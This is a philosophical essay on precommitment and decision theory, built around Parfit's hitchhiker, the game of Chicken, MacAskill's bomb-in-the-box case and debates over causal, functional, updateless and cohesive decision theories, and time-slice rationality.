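People also bind themselves before they have thought of everything that matters. *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes that an agent should revise its commitments when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered. The agent then follows the policy it would have been right to commit to at the outset if it had been aware of that possibility. It does not revise its commitments merely because it learns which of the possibilities it foresaw is true. This guards against some of the worst mistakes, but it also makes the commitments less reliable. The traveller at the cash machine can keep his thousand dollars if he thinks of a reason not to pay that had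 never occurred to him in the desert. The driver may expect him to find one and so refuse to take him.

A decision-maker is under the most pressure to bind itself early when a rival can do the same. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, he gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window leaves his rival a choice between −1 and −10, so the rival swerves. Each driver therefore wants to do it first.

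Suppose that each must decide whether to bind himself before he can see what the other has done, and that a motorist who stays free will swerve. If c is his credence that his rival is bound, binding himself is worth

(1 − c) × 1 + c × (−10) = 1 − 11c,

and staying free is worth −c. Binding is better if c is below 1/10. Two motorists who each think that the other is 5 per cent likely to be bound will therefore both bind themselves and crash, though each chose the best policy by his own estimate. If one motorist in ten bound himself and everyone knew it, only one pair in a hundred would crash, so much of the danger comes from acting on poor estimates. Either motorist could avoid a crash by waiting to see what his rival does. But if he is known to wait and then give way, his rival has every reason to bind himself, so each may prefer not to find out about the other.

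An agent can also bind himself too late to affect the prediction, as when the predictor reads his DNA at birth. A causal decision theorist who adopts a general rule will therefore apply it only to predictions made after he adopts it. For earlier ones, binding himself to take one box would cost him $1,000. A reader of Schmied's essay makes the related point that people who make the great commitment will disregard only what they learn afterwards, because a broader commitment would look worse to them at the time.

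Schmied thinks that earlier predictions hardly matter for human beings, because nobody was predicting them accurately enough before they committed themselves. But when the stakes are as lopsided as the traveller's, a predictor who is right 51 per cent of the time is accurate enough. Lenders look at years of repayments, and employers telephone former managers. A man who became reliable last week gains nothing from it with either of them, though he already has to keep his word when breaking it would benefit him.

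## Should a later self who was never bound pay anyway?

The traveller has reached the cash machine. He didn't order his bank to pay the driver or agree to a penalty with a friend, and he won't feel guilty if he doesn't pay. Paying will cost him $1,000 and gain him nothing. Everyone in this debate agrees that he should have bound himself in the desert if he could. They disagree about whether walking away now would be a mistake.

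A driver who never errs leaves behind every man who is going to refuse to pay, so if a man she drove to town refuses, she misjudged him. She may have misread his face, or she may have seen correctly that he sincerely expected to pay, and he changed his mind in town.

### What four decision theories recommend

Under causal decision theory, he should refuse to pay. Nothing he does at the machine can change the driver's forecast, so the only effect of paying that he cares about is losing $1,000. Evidential decision theory gives the same answer, as it does with two transparent boxes, because he already knows what she forecast.

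Under functional decision theory, he should pay. He evaluates each option by supposing that his decision procedure chooses it wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) illustrates this with a calculator. If you correctly predict that it will show 76 for 34 + 42, your prediction and its display both depend on the addition function. Similarly, a good forecast of the traveller's choice and the choice itself both depend on how he decides. With a driver who is right nine times in ten, he therefore compares an expected $899,100 for paying with $100,000 for refusing, although he can see that he has already arrived. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares accept this consequence. They write, in a passage quoted in MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), that their agent chooses well by "imagining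 worlds in which her observations were different".

Under updateless decision theory, the traveller also pays, but for a different reason. He follows the policy that had the highest expected utility given the credences he held before the driver stopped, which was to pay on arrival. To identify that policy, he needs only his earlier estimate of how each policy would affect his chance of a lift, so he does not need to know whether anyone has run his decision procedure.

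MacAskill, a critic of functional decision theory, argues that most predictors do not run the agent's procedure. A predictor could instead go by nationality, if Scots tended to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tended to take two. On the most natural reading, functional decision theory treats the link between nationality and choice as a mere correlation, so its followers should take both boxes, even if they adopted the theory because they wanted to take one.

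This objection is weaker in the traveller's case. The driver who reads faces sees the traveller's own forecast of what he will do. He made that forecast by thinking through what he would decide in town, so in effect he ran the procedure in the desert and she read the result. A driver who picks up Scots because Scots usually pay would treat him the same whatever he was going to do, so neither binding himself nor being ready to pay would have helped him with her.

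MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which procedure a physical process runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. Whether it does the same sums as ours depends on what its users take the sign to mean. Defenders of functional decision theory need to answer this objection, though the difficulty seems smaller when one person thinks through the same question twice.

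### The case for refusing

Parfit answered that the motorist had reason to make himself trustworthy, even though keeping his promise would then be irrational. MacAskill extends this to anything we can evaluate, including acts, characters and rules. The best character for the traveller may be one that pays, even though the best act at the machine is to refuse. He compares this to chess, where the winner is whoever gives checkmate, but people play better if they follow rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out early. He objects to the phrase "rational irrationality" because it suggests that the same thing is both rational and irrational, whereas in his view the disposition is rational and the act is not.

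He judges the act by a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain of the state of the world and the outcome of each option, as the traveller at the machine is, should choose the option with the highest utility.

Hedden argues in his thesis that only a present decision can be rational or irrational, so we cannot reply by judging the hitchhiker's conduct as a whole, from the desert to the town. He sets three conditions on anything a person rationally ought to do. She must be able to do it, she must believe that it is fully under her control, and whether it is an option for her must depend only on her present beliefs and desires. A hiker who doubts that she can ford a swollen creek is not irrational if she looks for another crossing, even if she could in fact ford it. A double with the same beliefs who could not ford the creek should get the same advice.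 Hedden thinks that only present decisions meet all three conditions, because a later self may reconsider before finishing a sequence of acts.

This means that neither decision was irrational for the traveller who changed his mind. In the desert he decided to pay and believed that he would do so, and given that belief he could not have decided better. In town he reconsidered and chose what was then best for him. His only error was believing that he would pay, and that belief was not irrational if he had good evidence for it.

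In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden gives a more general reason to treat a person's selves at different times like different people. Suppose a machine in New York scans a woman and destroys her body, and exact duplicates of her appear in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original woman, but Hedden argues that we can work out what each duplicate ought to believe from her evidence without settling that dispute. He is writing about belief, but the argument seems to carry over to action. If a machine had replaced the traveller with a duplicate on the way to town, we would not expect to need a theory of personal identity to work out whether the duplicate should pay.

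DiGiovanni applies this view to the wish to bind oneself and answers several objections. One is that the later self shares the earlier self's values, and so wants them both to benefit from the good forecast. He agrees, but points out that the later self can no longer make that forecast more likely. The earlier self is at fault for failing to bind the later one.

Another objection is that the later self is choosing a policy, and the policy of paying earns more. DiGiovanni replies that it earns more only from the perspective of someone who does not yet know the outcome. Insisting that the later self adopt that perspective assumes what supporters of updateless decision theory have to show. But the same complaint applies to him. Meacham observes that anyone who says an agent should obviously go by its current credences has assumed that standard decision theory is correct. So neither side can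 win by pointing out that the other uses a different standard.

People keep resolutions without any special device, but this may not mean that the traveller could too. DiGiovanni thinks that in ordinary cases the later self has its own reasons to comply. Someone who has worked up the will to go to the gym finds it easier to exercise than to turn back, and someone who promised to keep a friend's secret would feel guilty about telling it. DiGiovanni struggles to imagine working himself up to leave $1,000 in a transparent box and then feeling worse about taking it than about leaving it.

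### The case for paying

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, in which an agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and then carries it out. The alternative is to predict what one's later self will want and choose the best plan that self would be willing to follow, paying for a device to bind it if necessary. The resolute traveller reaches town without buying such a device.

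It is hard to explain why the later self should go along with the plan. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen answers that the later self has an incentive to keep the earlier self's resolve when doing so is best for the two selves together. This is plausible for someone who will face many such choices, but the traveller will face only one and has already received his share of the benefit.

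David Gauthier proposed a test that gives the later self more say. In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), he held that an agent should carry out a plan if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. The traveller passes this test and should pay, because paying leaves him with $999,000, and without a plan to pay he would probably still be in the desert.

Gauthier's test does not favour keeping every commitment. If a government vows never to pay ransom and kidnappers seize a citizen anyway, keeping the vow may leave it worse off than if it had said nothing. Under the test it should then give in, and kidnappers who understand this will not be deterred. The player in the coin game who sees heads should also keep his $100, because paying would leave him poorer than if he had never planned to pay. The test therefore supports keeping bargains that have worked, but an agent who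 follows it will still need to bind itself in order to make credible threats or profit from the coin game.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more informal case for paying. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, he says that in the desert he would gladly set up a bomb to blow off his arm in town if he did not pay. He then asks why he should not skip the bomb and "just, you know, pay in the city".

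DiGiovanni imagines that the traveller's mother, who values his survival as much as he does, finds him in town with the driver. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. Her son is already safe, so burning the money would do nothing for him. DiGiovanni thinks the later self is in the same position.

The comparison leaves out the forecast. The driver's decision to take the son to town did not depend on her expecting his mother to burn $5, so supporters of functional decision theory can agree that the mother should keep the money. If the driver had taken him only because she foresaw that his mother would burn it, they would say that the mother should burn it. The story would then be the original puzzle with a different person making the final choice, and many people would feel just as torn.

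Carlsmith's question has more force in the desert than in town. A man who can rely on himself to pay doesn't need a bomb and would be foolish to buy one. But as the toxin puzzle showed, someone who lacks this ability can't gain it just by seeing that it would be useful, and by the time he reaches the machine, it is too late for the ability to help him.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it matters that an agent who pays does better. They ask us to imagine hiding decision theory textbooks from a beloved daughter in case she adopts the correct theory and does worse in life. They think it would be strange if we didn't want her to follow the correct theory. Schwarz takes the main idea behind their theory to be that we should judge how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how good it is for the agent. He himself thinks that people who take both transparent boxes choose rationally, though most of them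 get only $1,000.

MacAskill replies that the best theory for the daughter depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of functional decision theory at the stake, we would hope that she followed something else, but we would not conclude that the theory was false. Its supporters can limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, but MacAskill notes that they have not managed to define this class.

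A related argument is that a sound theory should not recommend its own replacement. Meacham calls a rule self-recommending if the strategies its followers carry out are among those the rule ranks highest. No rule could pass this test for every agent, because someone who expects to lose her memory or her present values may have good reason to want her later self to follow another rule. Meacham therefore considers only agents who will update properly, keep the same values and almost certainly follow the rule. Even for them, evidential decision theory fails the test in the case with two transparent boxes, and causal decision theory fails it in Satan's Apple.

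This counts in favour of updateless decision theory, which Dai designed partly to avoid such conflicts. But a rule can be wrong even if following it would never lead anyone to abandon it, as with "Always follow this rule, whatever happens". Dai has become more cautious. In his exchange with DiGiovanni, he wrote that updateless decision theory still seemed better than any other specific approach he knew, but that it had many open problems and someone might well find a better one. He was even less willing to endorse building it into AI systems. If following the theory never leads to replacing it, those systems might use it for ever.

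### A bomb in the box

MacAskill tests the case for paying with an example in which sticking to the best policy is fatal. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Taking Right, which is empty, costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that he would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion times, and she left a note in which she says she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and has a happy life ahead of him.

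Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend paying the $100. According to MacAskill, functional decision theory recommends taking Left, even though the agent can see the bomb. The argument is that if the agent's procedure gives the answer "Left", it almost certainly gave the same answer in the simulation, in which case there is no bomb and he saves $100.

Before the prediction, taking Left is an excellent policy. The agent saves $100 and accepts a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, a good trade unless avoiding that death is worth more than $10²⁶ to the agent. If all eight billion people alive faced this choice and followed the policy, they would save $800 billion in total, and the chance that any of them burned would be less than one in a hundred trillion.

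Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, defends the recommendation by arguing that nobody should state a decision problem without saying how agents come to be in it. He says the predictor's error rate implies that things could have gone differently, and that we should judge a rule by how well it does across all the possibilities.

MacAskill objected that judging choices by earlier beliefs leads to absurd results. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. By her earlier beliefs, he says, she should choose avocado. Demski answers that the best policy by her earlier beliefs was to choose whichever she turned out to like. Demski is right, which is why the woman crossing the bay would do the same under an updateless rule as under an ordinary one. The two rules conflict only where someone's response to what she might learn affects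 other outcomes, as it does when a predictor is involved.

Demski has shown that the policy is good, and MacAskill can accept this. A causal decision theorist who heard about the game before the prediction was made would bind himself to take Left, if he could. The dispute is about someone who isn't bound to the policy and can see that he is the one in a trillion trillion for whom it has gone wrong. He gains nothing from what the policy would have saved in other cases.

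The example also leaves out what the simulated agent sees, as a commenter on MacAskill's post points out. If he sees a bomb, the prediction depends on what the agent does when faced with one. If he sees an empty box, he will take Left regardless of what he would do about a bomb. In both versions, an agent who finds Left empty takes it for free, so his policy only needs to specify what he does if he finds a bomb.

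| Policy on finding a bomb | The simulated agent saw a bomb | The simulated agent saw an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Pays nothing, with a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning | Pays nothing, with a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning |
| Take Right | Almost certainly pays $100 | Pays nothing, with a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of paying $100 |

In the right-hand column, taking Right is better even when judged in advance, so an updateless agent would save himself. The objection works only if the simulated agent saw a bomb, and in that case someone who sees a bomb may himself be the simulation. A selfish person would still take Right, because doing so saves his life if he is real and makes no difference to him if he is simulated. The commenter concedes that this version of the argument works for humans, who may care about themselves and not about their copies.

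Paying the driver and taking the box with the bomb both violate Guaranteed Payoffs. Anyone who would do the first but not the second needs a reason to treat the cases differently. The size of the loss is not enough, since the calculation already includes it. Gauthier's test does distinguish them, because the traveller who pays is better off than if he had never planned to. The man who takes Left is far worse off than if he had planned to take Right, which would have cost him $100.

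### Is it a defect to need binding?

If refusing to pay is right, a traveller who always chooses rightly may die in the desert because he cannot bind himself. His defenders can say that he was unlucky and that his theory is not to blame. Meacham finds this defence in Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's discussion of Satan's Apple, and calls it the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

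Schwarz describes them as concluding that ideally rational agents need a capacity for binding. But in the passage Meacham quotes from their paper, they make a weaker claim. They deny that lacking this ability is a deficiency, and add that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". In their view, Eve can be perfectly rational and still lose Eden. On Schwarz's reading, an Eve who could not bind herself would fall short of ideal rationality. Schwarz says he is somewhat sympathetic to this stronger view. If it is right, the stranded traveller falls short of ideal rationality because he could not bind himself, not because of what he decides about the fare.

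Meacham rejects the Binding Principle because he thinks it changes the subject. He compares it to a defence of causal decision theory in the Death in Damascus case. Death, a very reliable predictor, has written down the city where he expects a man to be tomorrow, and the man will die if he is there. The man can go to Damascus or Aleppo, but as soon as he leans towards one, he has reason to prefer the other. If he could toss a coin that Death cannot predict, he would have an even chance of surviving, and his choice would be stable. Some defenders of causal decision theory conclude that its difficulty with this case does not count against it, since the difficulty arises only for people without such a coin. Meacham answers that a man with a coin faces a different decision problem. Knowing everything would also be useful, but we do not excuse a theory's bad advice on the grounds that omniscient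 people would not need it.

The trouble can leave the man worse off. In a longer version, he starts halfway between the cities. He needs an hour to reach either one, and jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert at nightfall, five hours from now. Each step towards Aleppo makes him more confident that Death is waiting there, so he turns back towards Damascus, and the same thing happens. He wanders in the heat for four hours, although he could have foreseen this and would much rather have spent the time in a tavern. If he could bind himself to keep walking in one direction, he would. Meacham thinks this is partly the theory's fault.

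The appeal to binding also does not always help a causal decision theorist. If the predictor made her forecast before he was born, he cannot blame his poverty on being unable to bind himself, because any binding would have come too late to affect the forecast.

Meacham accepts a weaker principle, that we should not blame a theory for a result that no theory could avoid without binding. But there are rules under which the traveller pays without being bound. Meacham's own example is cohesive decision theory. An agent ranks complete strategies, which specify what to do in every possible decision problem, by

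value of s = Σ ic(w : s) × u(w), summing over possible worlds w.

Here u(w) is the value of world w, and ic(w : s) is the agent's initial credence in w, supposing it follows strategy s. The agent then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for its present situation. Even if the traveller never made a plan or a promise, he pays because he would have bound himself to pay.

Meacham also gives a version that uses the agent's current values and, in place of the initial credences, the agent's current opinion of what they were. A traveller who follows this version also pays, and what he ought to do depends only on his state of mind at that time. So one can accept time-slice rationality and still hold that he should pay. DiGiovanni's case for refusing requires the further claim that the later self should weigh outcomes by what it believes now. A reader of DiGiovanni's essay describes a position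 in between, a time-slice form of functional decision theory. Its followers would take one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem, but both boxes if they could see inside.

Cohesive decision theory has problems of its own. Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to use the first credences that the agent ever had. He prefers the credences it ought to have with no evidence at all, but philosophers disagree about whether there is a single correct set of these. He also admits that the rule gives bad advice to an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar. Suppose that an evening there without drinking is worth 10 to her, an evening at home 6, and an evening of drinking −20. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the rule tells her to go. If she is 80 per cent sure that she would give in, going is worth

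0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−20) = −14,

and she should stay at home. Standard decision theory tells her so, because it takes account of what her later self will probably do.

Meacham is right that the traveller's fate counts against the theories that leave him in the desert. As he says, it is not decisive, because the alternatives have problems too. For someone who accepts premises 1 and 2, the balance favours refusing to pay at the machine. The man there is not mistaken about the world or about what he wants, and the advice that would have saved him, to bind himself, applied to his choice in the desert.

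### Why it seems that our selves should agree

Many people feel that a person who abandons his own plan has gone wrong in a way that two people who disagree have not. Hedden illustrates this with a physicist called Frank, who favours one interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, another by mid-morning and a third at lunch, without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, but physicists at a conference who hold the same range of views do not. Hedden's explanation is that anyone with the same evidence should hold the same beliefs, and the physicists, unlike Frank at different times of day, probably have different evidence. This gives the traveller no reason to stick to his plan, because his evidence has changed.

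Critics of the time-slice view think that some norms span time. The philosopher Abelard Podgorski stresses that reasoning is a process, and that someone who has just learned a fact needs time to draw conclusions from it. If so, we have to assess how people think over a period as well as what they believe at each moment. That seems right, but a duty to finish one's reasoning properly is very different from a duty to keep a plan after learning that it no longer serves any purpose. Hedden mentions a view closer to what the traveller's critics need. Some philosophers, including Michael Bratman and Christine Korsgaard, emphasize that the ability to form intentions that guide later acts is important to rational agency. One might conclude that rationality requires the ability to bind oneself, a view Schwarz finds attractive.

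Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, tries to explain the feeling without taking a side. He compares two game shows. In one, you know that box A holds a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. You slightly prefer the beach, so you put a $50 voucher in box B. Moments later you change your mind and take box A, losing the voucher. In the other, a die roll has decided which box holds which holiday, with a five-in-six chance that the one you prefer is in box B. You put the voucher there, learn that your preferred holiday is in box A, and take that box. You lose $50 both times, but only the first loss seems foolish.

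Your first choice of box need not have been a mistake in either show. In the skiing case, putting the voucher in box B was reasonable as long as you thought there was at least an even chance you would still prefer the beach. Doody's explanation is that we all want to tell flattering but believable stories about ourselves, because we depend on other people's trust. We judge people harshly when they could have concealed something unflattering and did not. In the skiing case, you could have hidden your wavering by taking box B, but in the other show you could not have hidden your bad luck.

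This account suggests why refusing to pay the driver looks bad. Only a man who pays can describe himself as someone who keeps his word. But he has the desire to tell that story now, at the machine, so it gives him an ordinary reason to pay, not a duty to his earlier self. Doody adds that we should not fully trust our intuitions about imaginary agents who care only about money, since we find it hard to set this desire aside. The traveller is nearly such an agent, so the feeling that he ought to pay is weak evidence that he should. Real travellers usually do have the desire, and it can make them pay just as a conscience can.
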